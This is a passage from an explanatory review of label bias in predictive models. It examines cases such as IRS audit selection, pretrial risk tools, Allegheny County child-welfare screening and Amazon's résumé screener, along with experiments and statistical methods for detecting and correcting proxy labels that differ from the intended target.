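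The reversal happens because the two groups tend to make different errors. On the lower estimates, random audits disallowed at least one dependant on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues did not study why, but they suggest family structure plays a part. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child.

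The largest sums come from people who earn a good deal from a business but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. This group is disproportionately non-Black.

The mechanism is the same as in the hospital case. The gap between target and label is I, the under-reporting other than over-claimed credits, and it differs between groups among the biggest under-reporters. A high score at the IRS brings an audit, whereas at the hospital it could bring extra help.

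### How much of the gap the label explains

The IRS keeps the details of its selection rules confidential, so the evidence that the label causes the gap is partly indirect, but it is still fairly strong. Elzayn and colleagues trained a model to predict over-claimed credits, and it produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points among EITC claimants, close to the actual gap of 1.96 points. The IRS's choices were also much more closely associated with predicted over-claims than with predicted total under-reporting.

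The label does not explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who over-claimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 points. Some of the gap beyond that probably comes from prediction errors that fall unevenly by race. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and these more often lack the father's identity when the child appears on a Black taxpayer's return. This is a data error in an input, and better records could reduce it even if the IRS kept the same label.

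A related choice is between predicting whether a taxpayer misreported and predicting by how much. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) note that the algorithmic part of IRS audit selection has historically predicted only whether a taxpayer misreported, and they examine how this affects the distribution of audits by income. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drives the racial gap in audit rates among EITC claimants.

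Whether C is the wrong quantity depends on the goal. If the IRS wants to find as much unpaid tax as possible, C leaves out most of what the biggest under-reporters owe. If it wants to prevent improper credit payments, C is about right. The White House budget office has designated the EITC and two other refundable credits as programmes susceptible to such payments, so preventing them is a reasonable goal for the agency. But Congress does not require the IRS to put credit errors ahead of other under-reporting, and Elzayn and colleagues treat the priority as a policy decision. An agency might also want to deter evasion or spare honest people an audit, and neither label captures these goals well.

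Cost is the most practical objection to changing the label. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS selected returns by predicted total under-reporting instead of predicted credit errors, the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of EITC audits would rise nearly tenfold.

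Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra tax found would far exceed this cost. But the IRS has a limited number of examiners with the right training, so in the short term it would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns. When the researchers kept the share of business returns fixed, ranking by total under-reporting selected more Black claimants than it had without this limit, but still fewer than ranking by credit errors did.

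### What the IRS has changed

Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In a second letter, the IRS (2023) told Wyden that its own work with the Treasury had validated the study's general findings. The agency promised far fewer audits by mail focused on refundable credits, a change in how its scoring uses information about where children live, and trials of two other ways of selecting EITC returns.

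*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a follow-up report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the responsible division started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a fall of 53%. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. This shift should reduce the overall gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers, because EITC audits contribute so much to it. It would not by itself change the ratio of Black to non-Black audit rates among EITC claimants.

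The IRS also introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024, but it still runs within the Dependent Database. One of the two trials uses machine learning to predict whether people qualify for refundable credits, so it aims to improve the prediction of roughly the same label as before. The other selects EITC returns for audits of business expenses, so its target is closer to total under-reporting. That trial began in August 2024 and conducts its audits by mail, which could make auditing business expenses much cheaper.

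According to the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), an advisory group, the IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from each stream of work, a method that did not account for differences between people who claim the EITC late in the tax season and those who file early. It now adjusts its selections during the season to find the most productive cases.

When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither trial had produced results, and the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. The IRS said it would use the published disparities as a baseline and agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selects every year. It had worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records, but records for fathers remained incomplete, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers.

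The IRS's main performance measure for the Dependent Database is also flawed. The measure is the no-change rate, the percentage of audits that yield no additional revenue. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, points out that if a taxpayer never replies, the IRS closes the case as a change, so the audit looks like a success. A taxpayer may not reply because the claim was false or because the letter went to an old address.

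IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond to letters. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it could end up selecting people who are unlikely to respond. Any new model the IRS judged by the same measure could have this problem, whatever label it was trained to predict. GAO recommended calculating the rate without nonresponse cases. The IRS agreed, and in January 2025 it said it planned to make the change that June. GAO also found that some of the program's risk scores vary by sex and had not been updated since 2001.

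Staffing may now be a greater obstacle than modelling. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, IRS audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. Audits of hidden business income need experienced examiners, so the staff losses make the study's main recommendation harder to follow.

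### Re-arrest and re-offending

More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to release before trial, according to a 2019 estimate that Liu and colleagues cite. The goal is to release as many defendants as possible without endangering the public. When the tools predict new crimes, the usual label is re-arrest.

An arrest requires both an offence and a police response to it. Leaving aside wrongful arrests and repeat offences,

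P(arrest | group) = P(offence | group) × P(arrest | offence, group).

If the last term differs between groups, people who are equally likely to offend can get different scores, as with uneven diagnosis in the diabetes example. Coston and colleagues cite extensive research showing racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates.

Some developers and evaluators count only arrests for violent crimes because they believe the police treat these more evenly. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police reports of violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016, which often record the offender's apparent race even when the police made no arrest. This let them estimate the chance of arrest given an offence.

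The chance of arrest differed by race, but the size and direction of the difference depended on the characteristics of the crime. Arrest rates also varied greatly by place and type of offence. A single adjustment to correct the label, such as lowering every Black defendant's score by a fixed amount, could therefore improve the scores for one offence or state and make them worse for another.

The study could test the label only for crimes that came to the attention of the police, and it did not examine any particular tool or any defendants' scores. Witnesses may also be wrong about an offender's race. The method would hardly work for drug offences, because there is seldom a victim to report the crime and the police mostly learn of it by making an arrest. Drug arrests also depend most on where officers choose to look, which is a central worry about predictive policing.

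### Removal from home in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before they decide whether to open an investigation. The goal is to find children in danger. Nobody has a complete record of which children came to harm, so the developers trained the tool to predict whether the county would later place the child in foster care.

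Removal is a decision label because it depends on what a caseworker reports and what a judge accepts, as well as on what happened to the child. It is also nearly a selective label, because the county rarely removes a child from a family it has not investigated. An early version of the tool also predicted whether someone would call about the same child again, and calling is a decision by a neighbour, teacher or relative.

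The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool predicts how the community and the agency will behave and does not directly predict which children will suffer harm. She also objected that the county has far more data on families who use public services than on families who pay for private ones, so poverty itself can look like risk.

The developers' best reply is a comparison of the tool's removal scores with hospital records. As Coston and colleagues recount, Vaithianathan and co-workers found that the scores also identified children at higher risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay because of injury, and concluded that placement in foster care was "a reasonable proxy for child harm". Unlike removal, an injury is not a decision by the child welfare agency, so this finding is evidence that the scores carry information about danger.

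The scores' ability to predict injuries is weaker evidence about bias. Suppose caseworkers removed Black children in less dangerous situations than White children. The scores could still rank children roughly correctly within each group, and so predict injuries, while overstating the danger to Black children compared with White children. Detecting this would require comparing injury rates between Black and White children with the same score, much as the hospital auditors compared illness.

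Injuries are also an incomplete measure. Coston and colleagues describe screeners as judging both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and neglect often leaves no injury for a hospital to treat. Hospital records may also share some flaws of removal records, because families differ in how readily they take a child to hospital, and hospital staff are among those who report families to the county.

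### Amazon's résumé model

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's résumé model comes from an October 2018 Reuters article by Jeffrey Dastin, who relied on unnamed people familiar with the project. They said that a team began work in 2014 on software to find the best job applicants quickly by rating them from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but could not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways, and eventually disbanded the team.

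People often cite Amazon's résumé-screening tool as a standard example of a model that copied biased hiring decisions. That may well be right, but the label it was trained on is not public. Reuters reported that the models learned from résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men, but did not establish whether they were trained to predict who was hired, who did well in the job, or who resembled earlier applicants.

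A shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself teach a model to penalise them. If Amazon had hired equally qualified men and women at the same rate, the word "women's" would have been of little use in predicting hiring decisions. The reported penalty therefore suggests either that women had fared worse in past decisions, and the labels carried that prejudice into the model, or that the team made a data error by training the model on successful résumés without properly comparing them with rejected ones.

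It is also unclear how much Amazon used the software. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. No outside researcher has published an audit of the model or its data, and there are no public figures for how much it lowered women's ratings. These gaps make the case weak evidence, though it is still useful as a warning.

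### Sorting the cases

One way to sort these labels is by whether perfect records would make them match the outcome of interest. Even if the IRS knew every over-claimed credit to the dollar, it would not know how much tax each person had failed to report, so over-claimed credits are the wrong quantity for finding unpaid tax. If the police caught every offender and nobody else, re-arrest would match re-offending, so the fault is unequal measurement of roughly the right quantity. Perfect records of removals or hires would only describe more exactly what caseworkers, judges and recruiters had decided.

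| Case | Goal | Label | What researchers could examine | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS audits | Find unpaid tax | Over-claimed refundable credits | Tax returns, ordinary audits and random audits | Wrong quantity |
| Pretrial release | Release defendants without endangering the public | Re-arrest | Police reports of violent crimes, without tool scores | Unequal measurement |
| Allegheny County | Protect children in danger | Removal from home | Scores and hospital records, in the developers' own study | Decision label |
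| Amazon | Find the best candidates | Probably past hiring decisions | Nothing beyond press accounts | Probably a decision label |

The quality of the evidence falls steeply down the table. Only in the tax case could researchers change the label while keeping the population and inputs the same, and only there did random audits measure the target for people the agency would not normally have audited. In child welfare, researchers can use hospital records to partially check the label against harm. In hiring, a comparable test would require job performance data on rejected applicants, which no employer has.

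## Experiments that retrain a model on a different label

In the tax and hospital studies, researchers went beyond an ordinary audit by training new models on other labels, changing nothing else, and checking which people ranked higher as a result. Researchers have since tried versions of this experiment on knee X-rays, diabetes and tumour scans, and a new label has not always closed the gap between groups.

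### What changing only the label isolates

The experiment needs one set of records that contains two plausible labels, L and L′. Researchers train the same kind of model on each label, using the same people and the same features, and get two scores, R and R′. They then set thresholds t and t′ at which both models select equally many people from held-back records, and compare

P(group A | R > t) with P(group A | R′ > t′).

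An audit of a single model can show that Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score, but the label is only one possible cause. The developers may have had too few records of Black patients, or less complete ones, or trained the model on a different population. Two models trained on the same records with different labels share those faults, so any difference between them must come from the label or from chance variation in training.

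The shared faults can still affect the size of the difference. At the IRS, for example, gaps in birth records make it harder to predict over-claimed child credits but presumably matter little for predicting hidden business income.

A new label may also leave part of a gap in place. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows this in a simplified example with male and female applicants. Let μ be a model trained on the true label, and ν a model trained on a label that gives men an average advantage of 2b. Then

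bias(ν) = bias(μ) + 2b · E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))].

T(X, m) and T(X, f) are the same application with male-presenting and female-presenting features, and π is the probability that such features belong to a man. Replacing the distorted label with the true one removes the last term but does not remove bias(μ), which can be large even when the label is correct.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined models that outline tumours on scans and work less well for younger patients. In one experiment, label quality had no meaningful effect on the gap. Younger patients' tumours were 66% larger and more varied, which may simply make them harder to outline. Training on biased labels widened the gap, so the labels mattered, but they don't seem to have been its original cause.

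Researchers can also start with labels they treat as correct and corrupt them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), unfairness grew with label bias in every experiment, and the effect was considerably larger than that of having few records from the disadvantaged group. Even weak label bias could have a sizeable effect. In this design researchers know the true label, but they choose the pattern of errors, and real errors may follow a different one.

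### Knee pain and the X-ray grade

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists see the same amount of damage on an X-ray. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the standard way of grading X-rays, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, might miss causes of pain inside the knee. Pierson et al. (2021) tried to distinguish between these explanations by training a model on patients' own reports of pain.

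The data covered 4,172 people in the United States who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 observations was for one knee at one visit. Patients rated their pain on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the others, nearly all of whom were White.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients, and tested it on the remaining 1,295 patients. They compared the pain of people with equally severe disease, measuring severity once by the radiologists' grade and once by the network's prediction.

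| Pain gap between | Gap in points | Gap at the same X-ray grade | Gap at the same network prediction | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.2 to 11.8.

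Reported pain depends on many things besides the knee, but the network is given only the X-ray, so it can learn only the part of pain that correlates with something visible in the image. The main danger is that the network was using clues to a patient's race or weight, which an X-ray may also contain. Pierson and co-workers found that its predictions remained almost as closely related to pain when they held race, income and education constant, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did among patients with a similar body mass index. Holding constant the 19 features that radiologists score made no real difference either. The network had apparently found signs of painful disease that radiologists don't record, but nobody knows what those signs are.

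This comparison changed more than the label, because it was with radiologists' grades rather than with a network trained on those grades. The team did train such a network to check its methods. That network reproduced the grades closely (R² = 0.87), so its predictions would probably have explained little more of the racial gap than the grades themselves.

The result also depended on which patients were in the training set. When the researchers removed every Black patient, the network trained on the pain label still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

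Doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with worse grades. Pierson and co-workers simulated a rule that reserves surgery for knees with severe pain and severe disease. When they replaced the grade with the network's prediction, keeping the number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained.

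### Diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* compares two labels for diabetes using 2011–2018 data on 18,000 adults from a US health survey. Every participant had a blood test, so the data include some cases that no doctor had diagnosed. One model was trained on doctors' diagnoses alone. Another used the same inputs but was trained on a label that counted people as diabetic if they had either a diagnosis or a positive blood test.

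The model trained on the combined label was close to calibrated for that label in all four racial and ethnic groups, while the model trained on diagnoses scored every group too low.

A well-fitted model trained only on diagnoses must give lower risks on average than one trained on the combined label, because the combined label includes every diagnosed case and adds others. The more informative finding is that the shortfall differed between groups. The article suggests that access to care explains some of the difference, because Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health, so doctors have fewer chances to notice the disease.

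At a screening threshold of 1.5%, the combined-label model would recommend a test for 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. The comparison shows that the diagnosis label produces scores that are too low, but without matching figures for the model trained on diagnoses, it does not show how many people would miss a test as a result.

A hospital would struggle to copy this experiment, because it usually has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how such results can mislead a model that looks for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, in an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). When a recording looks normal, doctors may test the patient only because of something the recording doesn't show,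 such as severe chest pain. A normal recording can then go with a higher risk of disease among tested patients, although it does not among everyone else. Doctors' opinions therefore still affect the training data when the label is a test result, even though a test result looks more objective.

### Looking for a distorted label in a small sample

Retraining on several labels takes a lot of data, so an early warning that needs less data would be useful. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose one called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. They train the autoencoder on increasingly large samples from one group of patients and record how quickly its errors fall. They use this to estimate how many patients the autoencoder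 needs to learn the group's patterns. The metric, AEq, is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

If a label picks out similar kinds of patients in two groups, their AEq values should be close. Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the hospital cost data, using 1,024 patients balanced by race, or 3% of those available. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the AEq values of Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. The difference was also significant when the label was avoidable cost. There was no clear difference when the label was chronic conditions (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). In the low-risk group, AEq values differed by race under all three labels, and the difference was smallest under chronic conditions.

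AEquity's result on a small sample matched the full audit's, which is encouraging. But AEquity checks whether a label selects similar patients from each group, without measuring their medical need, so a label could pass even if it had little to do with need. AEquity could also wrongly reject a perfect label if Black and White patients who need help tend to have different illnesses, because the label would then select dissimilar patients from the two groups.

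In its other test of label choice, the team used data on 400 people from a national health survey to compare death within one year and death within five years as labels. The racial difference in AEq was 1.00 for one-year mortality and 0.60 for five-year mortality, so the team preferred the five-year label. But the two labels measure different things, so neither is a distorted version of the other, and a hospice looking for people in their last year of life would still want the one-year label.

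Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that if AEquity finds a distorted label, developers still need a better one, which can be expensive to obtain. They did not look for label bias in their own chest X-ray data because no better labels were available. The metric also cannot show why a label is distorted. It seems most useful for deciding which labels to examine more closely.

### Choosing among several defensible labels

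Often no single label is clearly right. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, ask how much the choice then matters to the people concerned. They combine the predictions of several models, each trained on a different label, into an index

R(x) = α₁R₁(x) + α₂R₂(x) + … + αₖRₖ(x),

where the weights α are at least zero and add up to one. Putting all the weight on one label is a special case. Some agencies already use scores like this. A tool in Allegheny County that ranks homeless people for housing adds together the predicted chances of a mental health hospital stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits within a year.

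The researchers applied the index to the synthetic version of the hospital data, with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the labels. As in the original retraining, the choice of label modestly affected the share of costs and illness found in the top 3% of patients, but it changed the Black share of that group by more than ten percentage points. The Black share was highest with 95% of the weight on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost, though this weighting does not necessarily identify the sickest patients.

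They also measured how many individual decisions depended on the weights. Changing the weights could move nearly 5% of patients into or out of the selected group. As a baseline, models that fit a single label almost equally well can still disagree about particular people, and this affected between 1% and a little over 2% of decisions. The comparison is rough because, by the formulas given, the single-label figures are shares of the selected patients, while the 5% is a share of all patients. Still, it suggests that switching labels did more than reshuffle people at random.

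When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people under every weighting of the three labels. A hospital can defend selecting those people without deciding which label is best. The proportion was lower when there were fewer places, so the choice of label matters most for small programmes. Agreement between the labels provides little reassurance if they share a flaw, and all three leave out illness that no doctor has found or treated.

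### What a successful relabelling leaves open

Nearly all of this evidence comes from past records, so it shows whom a different label would select but not whether those people would end up healthier. No surgeon used the knee network's predictions to choose patients, and Pierson and co-workers note that no trial has specifically shown that the benefit of knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. A direct test would randomly assign clinics to the old or the new label and compare their patients' health a year or two later.

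The result also depends on which label researchers evaluate the model against. In the tumour study, using flawed labels for evaluation distorted the measured gap between age groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* calls this the "Biased Ruler" effect. The hospital auditors guarded against it by also using blood tests and blood pressure.

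Even when retraining clearly succeeds, the result does not show whether the original failure was bias, data error or a misspecified objective. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the knee study as an attempt to remedy health disparities, which fits the bias reading. One could also call the X-ray grade an inaccurate measurement of disease, and its replacement a correction of bad data. Or the grade could measure visible joint damage accurately but be the wrong target, because the purpose of treatment is to relieve pain. Under all three readings, the pain-trained network should explain more of the racial gap.

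Choosing between these readings requires information from outside the experiment, such as what the label was meant to record. In the diabetes example, testing everyone and recording the results as diagnoses would remove most of the gap between label and target, which supports the data error reading. The knee grade is harder to classify because radiologists use it to describe a joint, while surgeons use it to help decide whose pain to treat.

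## Formal analyses of the label as a mismeasured outcome

If a hospital knew exactly how its label misstated the target, it could correct its scores by arithmetic, without training on a new label. This is the main appeal of treating the failure as a data error. Much of the mathematics of label bias concerns what you need to know before attempting this correction.

### Two groups with different costs

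A hypothetical hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a patient in group A and $1,600 on each condition of a patient in group B. Its model predicts every patient's annual cost perfectly. Among patients with a predicted cost of $8,000, those in group A have four conditions and those in group B have five.

Write a(g) for the spending per condition in group g, and count need in conditions. Then

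cost = a(g) × need,

so a patient in group g with score r has a need of

r / a(g).

At every score, patients in group B have 25% more conditions than patients in group A. The gap is one condition at a score of $8,000 and two at $16,000. A better model cannot narrow the gap, because this one already predicts cost without error. But if the hospital knows a(g), it can recover the exact number of conditions by dividing each score by a(g). On the data error interpretation, cost is a measure of illness that is 20% too low for group B, and the remedy is to correct the measurement.

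### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A model can predict cost perfectly only if its inputs include each patient's group or something that reveals it. A patient with four conditions costs $8,000 in group A and $6,400 in group B. Suppose the groups are the same size and equally sick. If the model's only input is the number of conditions, its best prediction for both patients is $7,200, and patients with equal scores are equally sick. Adding group to the inputs makes the cost predictions perfect, but group B patients are then sicker than group A patients with the same score.

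Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove a general version of this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Let L be the label, T the target, X the existing features and Z the extra ones. The simple model is S = E[L | X] and the complex model is K = E[L | X, Z]. The complex model predicts the label at least as well as the simple one. For the target, their theorem can be rearranged to give

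E[(K − T)²] − E[(S − T)²] = E[Var(K | X)] − 2E[Cov(K, T | X)].

The first term on the right measures how far the extra features spread out the predictions for people with the same X. The second measures how well that spread follows the target. The extra features do harm when the average covariance is less than half the average variance. In the invented hospital, patients with the same number of conditions have the same need, so the covariance is zero and all of the spread is error.

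The condition is simpler when the complex model has only one extra feature and that feature enters linearly. Dropping the feature is guaranteed to help if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs, or if it is correlated with the label but not with the target. If the label differs from the target only by independent noise, the usual advice holds and more information generally improves both predictions.

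The paper explains the condition with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person under heavier policing has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there. That person is then more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again, so a model trained on arrests will raise the person's score when it should lower it.

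Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. Their simple model used age and number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had real data on re-arrest but none on re-offending, so they simulated it, using the formula

P(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ),

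where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district. The simple model ranked people better by simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. The test shows how much depends on ρ. It does not show what ρ is, so it cannot tell a court which model to use.

The medical test is stronger because it includes a measure of need. The researchers used the synthetic version of the hospital audit data to train two models that predict future cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic facts such as race, sex and age. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients.

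A hospital that had only a cost label could therefore have improved its choices by removing inputs. But this result comes from one dataset, and the researchers kept only measures of current health, which one would expect to predict later health well. Removing inputs at random would not have the same effect.

### Keeping the feature and modelling the error

Dropping a feature also discards any information the feature carries about the target. Mikhaeil and colleagues keep the feature and add a second model of how the target produces the label. They give the example of diabetes and health insurance, citing research that found doctors have missed about 29% of diabetes cases among uninsured Americans and 16% among insured ones.

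The simplest version divides the chance of a diagnosis by the share of cases that doctors find. A 2% chance of a diagnosis then means a 2.4% risk of diabetes for an insured patient (0.02/0.84) and 2.8% for an uninsured one (0.02/0.71). Their own, more detailed model gives each person an unobserved severity of disease and assumes that an uninsured person must be sicker than an insured one before a doctor diagnoses them. It also assumes that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it.

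The researchers fitted this model to diagnoses alone and checked it against blood tests. It was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people and performed almost as well as a model trained on the blood tests. It also did better than ordinary models trained on diagnoses, with or without insurance status as an input.

This is a favourable case because there were good outside estimates of how many cases doctors miss. In a simulated example about arrests, the researchers gave their model wrong values for two quantities that the data could not reveal. Both mistakes made its predictions less accurate, but the relationship between policing and criminal behaviour was the important quantity to get right for avoiding systematic errors between neighbourhoods.

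This kind of correction also has to use the characteristic that distorts the label. If that characteristic is race, the correction treats people differently by race, which Mikhaeil and colleagues warn may be unlawful in the United States.

### Causal graphs of a biased label

It would help to know whether a label is biased before trying to correct it. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) approaches this question using causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The paper distinguishes labels that the target causes from labels that cause the target.

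A diagnosis is a label that the target causes, since having diabetes leads to a diagnosis of it. Such a label is unbiased in their sense if it is independent of group once the target is known:

L ⊥ group | T.

Among people with diabetes, the chance of a diagnosis must be the same in every group, and so must the chance of a mistaken diagnosis among people without it. High blood pressure as a proxy for a later stroke would be a label that causes the target. There the condition is reversed, so that people with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke whatever their group:

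T ⊥ group | L.

These conditions determine what an audit against a proxy can prove. Suppose the target causes the label and the label is unbiased. If scores are calibrated across groups for the target, they must also be calibrated for the label, because in this kind of graph group membership can affect the label only through the target. So if an auditor finds a gap in the label between groups at equal scores, there is also a gap in the target. If the auditor finds no gap in the label, there may still be one in the target, because a noisy label can hide it.

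Under some technical assumptions, scores that are calibrated across groups for a biased label cannot also be calibrated across groups for the target. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases to check this. The model they trained on a biased label looked fair when they judged it by that label, but unfair when they judged it by the true outcome. The unfairness also appeared when they used either of two unbiased labels, though it looked smaller with the noisier one.

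They then used the synthetic hospital data, treating spending as a biased label and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When a model predicted spending without using race, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score but had fewer chronic conditions. Adding race to the inputs nearly eliminated the gap in spending but widened the gap in conditions. An auditor who saw only the spending data might have recommended adding race to make the system fairer.

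To find biased labels with this method, someone has to draw the graph and have at least one label they are willing to call unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear how to proceed without such a label. Even the number of chronic conditions may be biased, because it leaves out undiagnosed illness.

### Correcting errors when the decision changes the outcome

The methods so far treat the relationship between target and label as fixed. Guerdan and colleagues found that in the hospital data it seemed to depend on whether a patient was in the programme, and they propose a correction that allows for such differences.

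Let t be the decision, with 1 for enrolling a patient and 0 for not doing so. Let p be the label's false positive rate under that decision and q its false negative rate. For a patient with features x,

P(label = 1) = (1 − q) · P(target = 1) + p · (1 − P(target = 1)).

Solving for the target gives

P(target = 1) = (P(label = 1) − p) / (1 − p − q).

When high cost is the label for having many conditions, p is 0.37 and q is 0.39 outside the programme, so the denominator is 0.24. A 49% chance of high cost then corresponds to a 50% chance of having many conditions, and a 55% chance to 75%. The correction multiplies any error in the cost prediction by about four.

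By the same arithmetic, these error rates cannot apply to every patient, because anyone outside the programme with more than a 61% chance of high cost would have more than a 100% chance of having many conditions. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed error rates can be an unreasonable assumption, including for the hospital data. They make the assumption to focus on the effect of the decision.

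The correction goes into the loss function, so that the average loss on the flawed labels equals the average loss on the true target. The loss function also gives more weight to the kinds of people who seldom received the decision in question, because past decision-makers did not choose people at random. This works only if the features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

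They first tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the truth. With 60,000 cases, a model that did not correct for label errors or the effects of decisions was 47% to 56% accurate, depending on the error rates. The corrected model was 73% to 75% accurate when given the true error rates, close to the 77% of a model trained on the target, and 65% to 69% accurate when it had to estimate them. When false positives and false negatives were equally common, correcting only for the effects of decisions worked about as well as the full correction.

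Estimating the error rates requires what the researchers call anchor assumptions. One is that some people have no chance of the outcome, so any positive labels among them are false. Another is that some people are certain to have it, so any negative labels among them are false. A third is that the overall rate of the outcome is known, perhaps from a survey. A suitable pair of these assumptions determines both p and q.

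Guerdan and colleagues used data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon to show that a wrong anchor can make corrections for label error perform badly. Their target was new diagnoses of chronic conditions, to which they added artificial errors. A model trained on the original outcomes never estimated anyone's chance of a diagnosis at more than about 85%, so the assumption that somebody is certain to have the outcome was wrong. It would imply a false negative rate of about 15% even if the label were perfect. Corrections that relied on this assumption did badly, but one based on the overall rate of diagnoses and on people with no risk did well.

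The researchers could discover this only because they had data on the target. In ordinary use, a developer would see a corrected model and could not tell that the anchor was wrong.

Several imperfect labels can sometimes replace a true label. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) considers settings in which researchers have at least three error-prone labels and no true one. Comparing the labels can reveal a good deal about errors that occur separately in each, but much less about errors they share.

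### How wrong the labels would have to be

A more cautious approach is to leave the label as it is and ask how many errors it would take to overturn a conclusion. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, set a limit δ on the share of wrong labels,

P(L ≠ T) ≤ δ,

and have a computer search for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that the data allow. If the range is wide even when δ is small, an audit based on those labels shows very little.

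A small δ can matter a lot because the errors may be concentrated. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups and flags 100 in each. In both groups, 60 of the flagged people have a positive label, so the model looks equally precise for both. Now suppose 2% of the 2,000 labels are wrong, and all 40 errors are flagged people in group B who were wrongly labeled negative. The model is then right about 60% of the people it flags in group A and 100% of those in group B.

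Fawkes and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. By their assessment, 69% of the datasets have a proxy label problem, and all have at least one of three problems: a proxy label, a biased sample, or an outcome that the organisation's other policies influence. Small amounts of error were often enough to make a fairness measure uninformative. In one dataset, if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing, unfairness could reach its highest possible value.

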